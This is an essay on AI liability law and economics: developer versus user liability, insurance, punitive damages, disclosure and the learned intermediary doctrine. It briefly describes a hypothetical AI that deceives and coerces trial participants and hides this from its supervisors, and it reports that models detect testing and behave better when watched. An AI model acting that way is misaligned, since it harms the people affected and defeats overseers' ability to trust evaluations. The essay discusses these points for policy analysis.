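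Besides the comparison with electricity, Ball makes two arguments against leaving misuse to the courts. The first is that the foreseeability requirement would hardly limit liability, because intelligence is behind everything people do, so the developer of a human-level system could foresee almost any harm. The second is that juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. A single bad ruling could then set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

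The first argument works best against strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing for a customer's fraud, however foreseeable it was. The objection about juries is more serious, because a developer cannot easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues instead that developers should pay for the risks they impose on others, which is the standard economic response. Weil argues that regulations can get companies to adopt established safety practices but are poor at getting them to look for new ones. Weil sees the same weakness in negligence, because reasonable care requires only established practices. Under strict liability, a developer would profit from any safeguard that prevented more harm than it cost, whether or not a regulator had thought of it.

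That objection applies to Ball's safe harbour too. Suppose a certified developer finds a new $5,000 safeguard that would prevent $15,000 of expected fraud against third parties. If the standards do not require it, the developer saves nothing in damages by adding it, and a victim of an untraceable fraudster has nobody to sue. Ball hopes competition among the private certifying bodies would keep their standards up to date. It might, but developers would choose which body certified them, and they would have an obvious interest in standards that are cheaper to meet.

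So the choice depends largely on whether auditors would be better than developers who had to pay for misuse at identifying worthwhile safeguards. Hay and Spier expect makers to know more than regulators about how to improve their products. That favours liability, at least for hosted models, though Ball's worry about unpredictable verdicts remains.

### The shield for gun makers

Hay and Spier quote two bills that would have barred suits against gun makers for "damages resulting from the misuse of their products by others". Congress enacted a bar of this kind in 2005, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It has some exceptions, including one for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns.

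Ball's safe harbour at least requires an annual audit in return for protection, while the gun shield has no equivalent. A gun maker can qualify without showing that its designs are safe, so the threat of lawsuits over misuse gives it little reason to add, say, a lock that would stop a thief from firing the gun. The White House's March framework seems closer to the gun shield, because it would apply however weak a model's safeguards were.

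The argument for shielding makers from liability is stronger for guns than for hosted AI, because a gunmaker cannot see who is using a gun or switch it off after it is sold.

### Requiring assets or insurance

The law could require users to be able to pay for the harm they cause, instead of making developers pay for users who cannot. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares two ways of doing this. A minimum asset requirement excludes everyone with less than a set amount, which stops the people with the weakest reasons to be careful but also some who should be allowed in. A clinic with $100,000 might gain $50,000 a year from its AI agent and be able to afford the $20,000 of harm it can expect to cause, yet a $1 million requirement would exclude it. Shavell shows that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm.

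Compulsory insurance lets more people take part in a risky activity. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing a $1 million harm. That person expects to pay $1,000 if uninsured. With $500,000 of compulsory cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. If the insurer can observe how much care the person takes, it also rewards care with a lower premium. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the uninsured person's expected payment by $100 and the insured person's premium by $500.

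Compulsory insurance could restore the clinic's demand for safety. With full cover, the clinic's premium would be $20,000 a year without the emergency check and $5,000 with it, so even a clinic with $100,000 would spend $5,000 on the check. Hay and Spier doubt that compulsory insurance alone would lead makers to design safer products. The effect seems to depend on whether premiums vary with the product. If every clinic is charged the same premium whichever agent it uses, no clinic will pay more for a safer agent.

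If insurers cannot observe care, compulsory cover can give the clinic less reason to be careful, because it no longer loses its own money after an accident and the premium leaves it with less to lose. Shavell finds that an asset requirement may then be the better policy. Insurers can verify that a clinic has installed a particular check, but they will find it harder to verify that a nurse reads the logs attentively or that the check works as well as the developer claims.

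Neither requirement helps much with deliberate misuse, since a fraudster is unlikely to comply with it.

### Insurers are excluding AI

Insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US industry, has produced optional exclusions for generative AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them.

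Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers all sought approval to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of those requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big I, an association of independent insurance agents, reports an approval rate of just over 41%. But it also reports that regulators refused less than 1% of requests, so the difference between the two approval rates may come mostly from requests still awaiting a decision.

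Some of the exclusions are very broad. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that wording proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if a product merely incorporates it. Another insurer, AIG, also asked for permission to use exclusions but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

AI losses are difficult to insure partly because they may be correlated. An insurer can cover a thousand clinics cheaply if their accidents are independent, because only a few will claim in any year. If all thousand use the same model and an update makes it miss heart attacks, they may all claim at once.

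A business whose insurance excludes AI liability must pay any such liability from its own assets unless it buys separate cover, which startups have begun to sell. A solvent business still has good reason to be careful, because its own money is at stake. By Shavell's reasoning, insurance would have weakened that reason if the insurer could not observe how careful the business was. The larger loss is that insurers will not be setting premiums based on safety for deployers that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

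*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build up the AI insurance market. Without some such change, compulsory insurance could effectively ban any deployer that no insurer would cover.

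### When the developer cannot pay either

Residual liability assumes that the developer can always cover the shortfall. That is reasonable for a missed heart attack, but not for the largest harms that AI might cause. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable" because the victims could not bring a lawsuit or collect the award. Human extinction is the extreme case, but killing a million people would also qualify. Even at $1 million per death, the damages would total $1 trillion.

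A developer facing such a risk is in the same position as Shavell's injurer with $30,000. Suppose it has $50 billion in assets and a model that carries a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so it would turn down a $500 million safeguard that removed the risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the possible damages exceed what a company can pay, making them larger gives it no further financial reason to be careful.

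Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI. If that is right, ordinary damages leave most of the problem unaddressed, whichever company has to pay them.

One response, which Weil supports, is to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough capital. This would involve a cautious outsider before any accident happened. But insurers that are reluctant to cover a chatbot's mistakes are unlikely to offer $1 trillion of cover for a frontier model.

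The nuclear industry offers a different precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of American nuclear plants to carry insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears much of the risk of a very large accident. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that the Act might be a model for AI. Weil disagrees because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can make up for operators' weaker incentive to prevent accidents, whereas nobody yet knows what rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. That seems a good reason not to cap developers' liability, though unlimited liability would not enable a developer to pay $1 trillion.

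### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main proposal is to charge developers for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, while they can still pay. Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The developer with $50 billion could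 pay this, and the prospect of doing so would give it a reason to buy the $500 million safeguard.

However, a $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the full risk only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million, and the safeguard is again not worth buying. Courts could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but a $20 billion judgment would take a large part of the developer's assets. If the chance of a successful lawsuit were somewhat lower, the developer could not pay the necessary award.

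Current law is also a serious obstacle. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil expects that plaintiffs could rarely prove either. Courts are wary of awards many times larger than the actual loss, and in the clinical trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil would prefer legislation, so that developers know what to expect before the first case, but thinks state courts could change these rules themselves.

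A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. That is a fair answer when comparing liability with regulation, but awards of billions of dollars would still depend on whether a jury believes the chance was 0.2% or 0.02%.

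The proposal also depends on dangerous systems causing smaller harms first. Weil accepts that it would work poorly if such harms were unlikely, because the developer would then have little reason to expect a punitive award. A developer might also work to prevent the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this problem and suggested allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

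## What do developers know that deployers and users do not?

A clinic that has to pay for its AI agent's mistakes has good reason to buy a safer agent, but only if it can tell which agents are safer. The developer usually knows much more about an agent's safety than the clinic does, a gap economists call information asymmetry.

The $5,000 emergency check cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million harm by 1.5 percentage points, so it is worth $15,000 a year to a solvent clinic. A clinic that thinks the check cuts the chance by only 0.3 points values it at $3,000 and declines it. The clinic might decline even if it greatly overestimated the chance of harm, at 10% a year for example, because its decision depends on how much it thinks the check reduces that chance.

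Clinics would be very slow to correct this mistake through experience. If a clinic without the check has a 2% chance of an accident each year, about 90% of such clinics would go five years without one. About 98% of clinics with the check would do the same, so a single clinic could not tell the two agents apart. A developer with 1,000 clinics would expect about 20 accidents a year without the check and five with it, so it could probably see the difference within a year. But it would need the clinics to report back, because a heart attack at home appears in medical records and not in the developer's logs.

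### Buyers who misjudge risk

In 1977, the economist Michael Spence showed that makers in a competitive market who owe nothing for accidents will not take the right amount of care if buyers underestimate or overestimate safety (Daughety and Reinganum, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, 2010). Either error causes waste. For example, a clinic that believes a $20,000 check cuts the risk by three points would pay up to $30,000 for it, even if it prevents only $15,000 of harm.

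Strict liability on the maker solves the problem in Spence's model. The developer would run the $5,000 check because it would save $15,000 in damages, whatever the clinic thinks of the check.

When buyers underestimate harm, the best liability rule can depend on market power. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson find that strict liability still produces the right level of safety, but a maker with market power sells too little. If its market power is large enough, negligence works better, because a careful maker owes no damages and buyers who underestimate their own losses buy more. Since only a few companies build frontier models, this may be a reason to prefer negligence for developers, but not to excuse them from liability.

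### Buyers who cannot see safety at all

Suppose instead that clinics judge the odds correctly on average but cannot see how much care a particular developer took. In Daughety and Reinganum's analysis, the price cannot depend on that developer's care. A developer that added the emergency check would spend $5,000 per customer and could not charge more, so it leaves the check out. Clinics expect this and pay only what an unchecked agent is worth. Each clinic therefore faces $20,000 of expected harm a year, which a $5,000 check would have reduced to $5,000.

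The analysis concerns injuries to buyers, but a developer that nobody can sue has the same weak incentive if the buyer's loss comes from a patient's lawsuit.

Daughety and Reinganum conclude that strict liability is better in this situation unless litigation is extremely expensive. In the clinic example, the gain from the check is $10,000 a year. With the check in place, the chance of an accident is 0.5%, so extra legal costs would have to reach $2 million per accident to cancel the gain.

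Customers' inability to see how safe a product is also affects how hard companies look for safer designs. In the working paper *Product Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (1992; final version 1995) modelled a monopolist that pays for successive research trials. Each trial produces a design whose chance of causing injury is random, and safer designs cost more per unit to make. The firm learns how safe each design is, but customers see only the price.

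The developer's choice of design depends on whether its liability for an accident exceeds what it saves by making a less safe product. Leaving out the emergency check saves $5,000 and raises the risk of an accident by 1.5 percentage points, or about $333,000 saved per extra accident. If liability is higher than that, safer designs are more profitable, and the developer searches until it finds one that is safe enough. But it settles for a riskier design than it would if customers could see the risk.

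If the developer has to pay less than $333,000, riskier designs are more profitable, and the developer may even reject a design for being too safe. The paper's example is a very safe drug made from a rare plant. Its maker might keep working on a cheaper but somewhat less safe synthetic version.

That second outcome seems unlikely for safeguards trained into a model, which add little to the cost of serving each customer. It is more plausible for safeguards that cost money on every use, such as a second model that checks each answer.

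In the model, customers can infer a product's safety from its price. A firm with little liability charges a high price to show that its product is safe, because a firm whose dangerous product is cheap to make would rather charge less and sell more. A firm with heavy liability charges a low price to show the same thing, because high sales would expose the maker of a dangerous product to too many claims. AI prices also depend on computing costs, capability and competition for market share, so a clinic could probably infer very little about safety from them.

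### Why developers do not simply prove their systems are safe

A developer with an unusually safe model could publish the evidence and charge more. The second-safest developer would then have to publish too, or customers would assume it was no better than the rest. Daughety and Reinganum describe early economic models in which this continues until everyone discloses, so regulation is unnecessary. Those models assume that disclosure is free and that customers can believe it. If disclosure is costly, makers of less safe products stay silent.

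For voluntary disclosure to work, customers also have to be suspicious when a maker discloses nothing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that when a small fraction of customers always assume a product is safe, makers of both safer and less safe products earn higher profits and have less reason to disclose voluntarily.

A silent developer may also never have run the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms investigate risks more when they can keep bad results to themselves. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what firms know, but voluntary disclosure could still be better for society because firms choose to learn more. The same holds under negligence. Under strict liability, firms do not mind revealing risks, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory.

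### What a clinic can find out

When leading developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card that describes their tests and the results. Outside groups also run tests, and several projects score how much companies disclose.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for transparency on 100 items, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Seven companies in the middle, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 36.

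Some of the drop comes from new scoring items and newly added companies, so it does not prove that firms disclosed less. But some firms did. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it withheld these figures.

The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that business customers can obtain more information than consumers. But most of the items do not cover what a clinic would want to know, such as how often a model misses a heart attack when patients describe their symptoms in their own words. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but often give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and a model may score higher on questions that were in its training data. Companies were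 especially secretive about how people use their models after release, where a developer's information advantage over its customers is probably largest. For many of these topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

More recent assessments are also mixed. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies on information sharing. Three received B- or better, and six received D+ or worse. The full report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, ranks Anthropic highest overall, partly because it is relatively transparent, and credits OpenAI with a broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, and that nobody collects the standardised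 data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

When a clinic buys a finished agent, the underlying model's system card cannot cover everything the agent does with calendars and patient records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so clinics that buy different agents may be exposed to the same hidden fault. Most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a patient whose follow-up visit an agent cancelled might not know that software did it.

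Outside evaluators can fill only some of these gaps. Ramakrishnan points out that independent testing groups rely on developers to grant them access voluntarily, which gives them a strong reason not to offend the companies they assess. Former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of these groups and may still own shares in the companies. Injured plaintiffs have a similar problem, because many of the people qualified to testify for them have ties to the industry.

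Test results are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, its system card overstates its safety. A card might report that an agent fails to pass an urgent message to a nurse in 0.5% of cases when the rate with real patients is 2%. Outside evaluators and clinics that run their own trials have the same problem.

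Developers cannot fully trust their own tests, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. But a developer that hosts its model can compare test behaviour with records of real use, and it can examine the model's internal workings for signs that the model recognised the test. The problem therefore makes everyone less certain but probably increases how much more the developer knows than its customers. It also makes good test results weaker evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, a difficulty that strict liability avoids because it does not depend on whether the developer took reasonable care.

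### How lawsuits bring information out

In an American lawsuit, discovery is the stage when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. A plaintiff who gets past a motion to dismiss may therefore see internal test results, incident reports and staff messages that no customer could obtain.

The best evidence that this helps comes from other products. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that private litigants' investigations played a direct role in starting car recalls. Several studies also suggest that harm to a company's reputation deters it more than the damages it pays.

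Discovery has limits. Many cases settle before trial, and courts can keep commercially sensitive documents secret. User liability would also make the developer's records harder to reach. If the heart patient could sue only the clinic, she could still demand documents from the developer, but courts protect outsiders to a lawsuit more than they protect defendants.

Lawsuits can also produce information before trial. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, claims that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation for its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and pointed to its published safety scorecard. No court had decided between these claims when Ramakrishnan wrote, but OpenAI's answer shows that a record of testing can help a developer in court.

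Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes product liability as "information-forcing". A maker that must warn about dangers has to find out what they are. The duty to warn can continue after the sale if the seller "knows or reasonably should know" that its product poses a substantial risk. A developer could not avoid this duty by testing its model before release and then ignoring what happened to users.

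Sharkey's main example is prescription drugs. Clinical trials cannot reveal every side effect in a large and varied population, so drug makers must keep watching for problems and update their labels. In Sharkey's account, lawsuits give them a reason to do so promptly, and what they learn lets the regulator improve its requirements. AI models also have a much wider range of users and tasks after release than any test can cover.

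Sharkey also relies on a 2019 Supreme Court ruling that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about the danger from asbestos-containing parts that someone else had added. Sharkey suggests that an image generator's developer might likewise have to warn or add safeguards once it learns that others are adapting its model to produce abusive images of children. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ruling applied maritime law and covered products that required the added part, while an image generator works without abusive training material.

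### Disclosure rules in the European Union

European courts generally order much less disclosure than American ones. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, narrows the difference. An injured person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

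The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules would help the heart patient but not a clinic seeking to recover its own business losses, because only individuals can claim under the directive.

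To inform businesses before anyone suffers harm, the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give firms that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A company that builds a booking agent on such a model receives this information directly, but the clinic that buys the agent gets it only if that company passes it on. Free open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk.

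### Does liability punish developers for what they know?

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can make developers less willing to investigate risks. A company that studies its product's dangers can present the research as proof of care, but the research also creates evidence that the product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages. This problem has a long history in lawsuits over toxic substances. Ramakrishnan thinks it is especially worrying for AI because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their systems might do.

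Suppose a fault in a model has already caused $10 million of harm and will cause another $10 million if nobody fixes it. Victims can prove only 20% of their losses, because they cannot easily trace the harm to the model. An internal study would let the developer fix the fault for almost nothing, but it would also let past victims prove 80% of their losses. The developer expects to pay $4 million without the study (20% of $20 million) and $8 million with it (80% of $10 million). So it has a financial reason not to run a study that would prevent $10 million of harm.

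This seems to conflict with Polinsky and Shavell's finding that firms under strict liability do not mind revealing risks. A maker that will pay for all the harm whether or not it studies the risks loses nothing by studying them. In practice, however, as Ramakrishnan points out, victims must still prove causation under strict liability, and the developer's own research may be their best evidence. The objection is therefore weaker for the heart patient, whose messages to the agent are on record, than for the victim of a cyberattack who cannot tell which model the attacker used.

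The difficulty of tracing an attack to a model could also encourage riskier releases. A developer's logs may show that an attacker used a model it hosts, but there may be no such record if the developer publishes the model for download. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence at least partly offsets this advantage of publishing, because a court might find the decision to publish careless, while under strict liability the developer's carelessness is not at issue.

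A duty to investigate means developers gain less from not knowing about a danger. Under the "should know" standard that Sharkey describes, a developer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger that reasonable testing would have revealed. The plaintiff may still have to show that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard to prove when nobody ran the tests. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In one well-known ruling, Judge Guido Calabresi held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

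Ramakrishnan would also let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user's suicide. This would give the developer a strong reason to keep good test records, since it would need them to show it had been careful. The EU's presumptions should have a similar effect. A court cannot order a company to hand over a test it never ran, but a company without tests will have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

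Legislatures could go further and impose extra damages when a developer loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to find and disclose the harm. These damages would have to be larger where victims are less likely to win. In the example above, ignorance costs the developer $4 million, and that amount would have to more than double before the developer preferred to investigate. If victims could prove only 5% of their losses, ignorance would cost $1 million, and damages would have to rise more than eightfold.

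Mandatory testing avoids that problem because it does not depend on a victim winning a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan ultimately favours it, and wants independent firms or officials to have the power to check that developers investigate properly. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought command-and-control regulation might be premature and preferred to rely on tort law, but dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge. The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. California and New York require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

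A testing requirement works best for dangers that regulators have already identified. It is less useful for new kinds of failure, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may pass without being safe. Liability for actual harm still gives developers some reason to look beyond the required tests, though the objection applies to that extra research too.

Moving liability from developers to users would remove the legal penalty for knowing about a risk without giving developers a reason to disclose it. Daughety and Reinganum consider a firm that learns of a danger after the sale, when a warning would let customers avoid it. If the firm owes nothing for accidents, it has no incentive to warn them. Under strict liability or a duty to warn, it warns them if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan notes that market pressure alone discourages companies from investigating and publicising risks.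 The objection therefore justifies requiring testing as well as developer liability, but it does little to justify making users pay instead.

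## How does the learned intermediary doctrine shift the duty to warn?

Drug makers, like AI developers, usually know more about the risks of their products than the people who use them. Makers of ordinary consumer goods have to warn the user, but a maker of prescription drugs usually has to warn only the doctor, who is expected to understand the warning and judge what it means for a particular patient. Lawyers call the doctor a learned intermediary, and the same rule covers many medical devices. American courts have used the rule for decades to let makers hand part of their responsibility to a professional.

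### The rule step by step

Groban (2024), in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, set out the rule for the California Supreme Court. It works in three steps:

1. The maker warns doctors of every significant risk that the medical profession does not already know about. It can leave out risks that are speculative or negligible.
2. The doctor weighs the risks and benefits for the patient, recommends a treatment, and tells the patient what she needs to know to make her own choice.
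3. If the maker's warning was adequate, the patient has no warning claim against the maker, even if the doctor never passed the warning on. She may have a claim against the doctor.

For example, suppose a drug maker clearly warns doctors that a blood pressure pill can cause kidney failure in people with diabetes. If a doctor forgets this and prescribes the pill to a diabetic patient, the patient can sue the doctor but cannot sue the maker for failing to warn her directly. She could sue the maker if its warning had left out kidney failure.

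Groban stresses that the doctrine does not give makers immunity. The maker still owes the patient a duty of care, which it fulfils by warning her doctor, and it remains responsible for finding out about the risks. In California, a patient suing in negligence must show that a reasonably prudent maker would have known of the risk and warned about it. Under strict liability, she need only show that the best science of the time had revealed the risk or could have done so. Either way, she must also prove that the missing warning caused her injury.

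### The Aralen cases

Courts applied the rule before it had a name. In 1948 a New York court dismissed a claim over the death of a 13-month-old child from an overdose of a prescription medicine. The judge saw no reason to think that a doctor would prescribe a drug without knowing what its maker had said about it.

The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1967), an Eighth Circuit case that the drug's manufacturer lost. Maxine Cornish had taken Aralen, an arthritis drug, every day for about four years, and it permanently damaged her eyesight. Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a reaction that only a few unusually sensitive people would suffer. Some courts had accepted this argument for goods sold over the counter, partly because a label cannot help a buyer who does not know she is sensitive. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that a doctor who knew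 the symptoms would have an excellent chance of preventing the injury, especially one that developed slowly. The doctor's involvement therefore strengthened the case against Sterling.

The court also rejected Sterling's argument that Cornish's doctors were to blame for failing to keep up with the medical literature. If Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn the doctors, it was liable regardless of what they did or didn't do.

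Two years later the same court decided what counted as reasonable efforts. *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Yarrow* (Becker, 1969) upheld a $180,000 award to Irene Yarrow, a South Dakota woman who took Aralen from 1958 to 1964 and lost her central vision in both eyes. In 1961 a British journal had reported retinal damage in 2% to 3% of patients who took the drug for more than a year. Sterling waited until early 1963 to mail a special warning letter, which began by describing how helpful Aralen could be. The company printed about 248,000 copies for doctors and hospital staff.

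Yarrow's doctor, Robert Olson, did not learn of the danger from the letter. But a Sterling sales representative visited Olson every four to six weeks, and Sterling never told its representatives to mention the eye damage. The court held that Sterling should at least have had its representatives give the warning on the sales calls they were already making, though it did not require a personal visit to every doctor in the country.

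### Do doctors read and act on warnings?

In Yarrow's case, the trial judge found that Olson and other general practitioners received too much drug literature to read it all. In Cornish's case, Sterling had added the eye damage to its product cards in 1960, but the jury could have found that doctors did not regularly consult them. These findings suggest that sending a warning to a competent doctor may not be enough, but they come from lawsuits in which a warning had already failed, so they do not show how often doctors miss warnings.

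Doctors may also fail to pass on what they know. Davis (2007), in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl*, cites a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Only a third said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of drugs they were taking. Some of the other two-thirds had probably forgotten being told, but that is still a large share of patients.

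Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug that will blind 2% of them unless their doctors watch for early symptoms. The maker warns the doctors, but those treating 40% of the patients miss the warning, and 80 people go blind. If a court considers the warning adequate, the maker owes those 80 people nothing for failing to warn them. The maker has a strong reason to send doctors a good warning, but a weaker one to check whether they follow it or to look for a drug that doesn't need one. The ruling for Yarrow reduces this problem, because a maker that uses an ineffective method to warn doctors may not have warned them adequately.

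A doctor's inattention may help a maker whose warning was poor. In *Himes*, the device maker's lawyer said that the patient's doctor had never read the material the company sent, so a stronger warning would have made no difference and the company could not have caused the injury. Groban left that question open. If courts accept the argument, makers will be less likely to be held liable for leaving out a risk when doctors don't read their warnings. That seems bad for safety, though it follows from the ordinary requirement to prove causation.

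### Four premises

The doctrine assumes that the doctor understands the risk, knows the patient, chooses the treatment and can pass the warning on. *Conning the IADC Newsletters* quotes *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), in which a federal appeals court described a prescription as "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative".

Courts have also justified the rule on the ground that makers once had no reliable way to reach patients. Direct warnings might also interfere with a patient's relationship with her doctor, or frighten her away from a treatment she needs. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) relies on similar premises and asks whether AI that replaces a doctor should count as an intermediary too.

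The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of the law that courts may choose to follow, builds these premises into section 6(d). The maker must give reasonable warnings to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position, so a medical professional's involvement does not by itself relieve the maker of the duty to warn the patient.

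### Vaccines, contraceptives and advertising

Mass vaccination was the first major exception. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (Merrill, 1968), a man contracted polio after taking a polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in Montana. The court held that the maker could not rely on a doctor's judgment when no doctor was assessing each patient. *Reyes* applied the same reasoning to a baby who contracted polio after a nurse at a Texas health clinic gave her the vaccine. A nurse vaccinating a queue of people may understand vaccines well, but does not make the individual decision about each patient that justifies the learned intermediary doctrine.

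In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts required the maker of a contraceptive pill to warn women directly. A woman choosing contraception is usually healthy and plays a larger part in the decision than a patient who needs treatment for an illness. She may then take the pill for months without seeing a doctor. The FDA already required a leaflet for patients, so the maker had a way to reach them. The woman in this case had a stroke, and the leaflet mentioned blood clots in the brain but did not use the word "stroke". The court still indicated it would accept the doctrine for prescription drugs in general.

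New Jersey's highest court went further in *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), a case about Norplant, a contraceptive implant that its maker had advertised to women. The court held that a maker that advertises to patients cannot rely only on warnings to their doctors. Drug makers had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could hardly argue that they could not communicate with patients. Advertising also encouraged patients to ask for drugs by name, which made it harder to say that the doctor alone made the choice. The court thought the only premise of the doctrine that might still hold was that the subject was too complex for patients.

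Defenders of the doctrine reply that a patient who has seen an advertisement still needs a prescription from a doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient. The Restatement records both positions and leaves the question to the courts.

The Texas Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012). A woman being treated for Crohn's disease had watched the drug maker's video while receiving an infusion, and she later developed symptoms resembling lupus. A lower court created an exception for advertising to patients, but the Supreme Court reversed it and left the duty to warn the patient with the doctor. It also found no evidence that a better warning would have changed what the patient or her doctors did.

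The Texas approach is right that watching a video does not teach a patient to judge a drug's risks. That is a good reason to require the maker to warn the doctor, but a much weaker reason to excuse it from also warning the patient when it is already paying to speak to her.

### West Virginia's rejection and reversal

West Virginia's highest court refused to adopt the doctrine in *Karl*. In May 1999 Nancy Gellner's doctor prescribed Propulsid and gave her free samples from its maker, Janssen. She died on the third day after she began taking it. Janssen argued that it had adequately warned the doctor, and that Gellner should never have received the drug because of her other conditions and medicines.

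Chief Justice Davis thought the justifications for the doctrine were largely out of date. Spending on consumer drug advertising had grown from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001. If drug makers could warn patients in all the situations covered by exceptions to the doctrine, they could warn them in other cases too. Ordinary rules for dividing fault could settle how much a careless doctor and a careless company each owed. The makers also profited from the drugs and knew the risks, while patients suffered the injuries.

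A separate opinion in *State Ex Rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* argues that a maker has little reason to be brief or clear when the reader is "learned", so its instructions can run on for pages. That fits the finding that Olson could not read everything drug companies sent him. But a patient needs a simpler warning than a doctor does, so a maker that had to warn both would probably need two versions.

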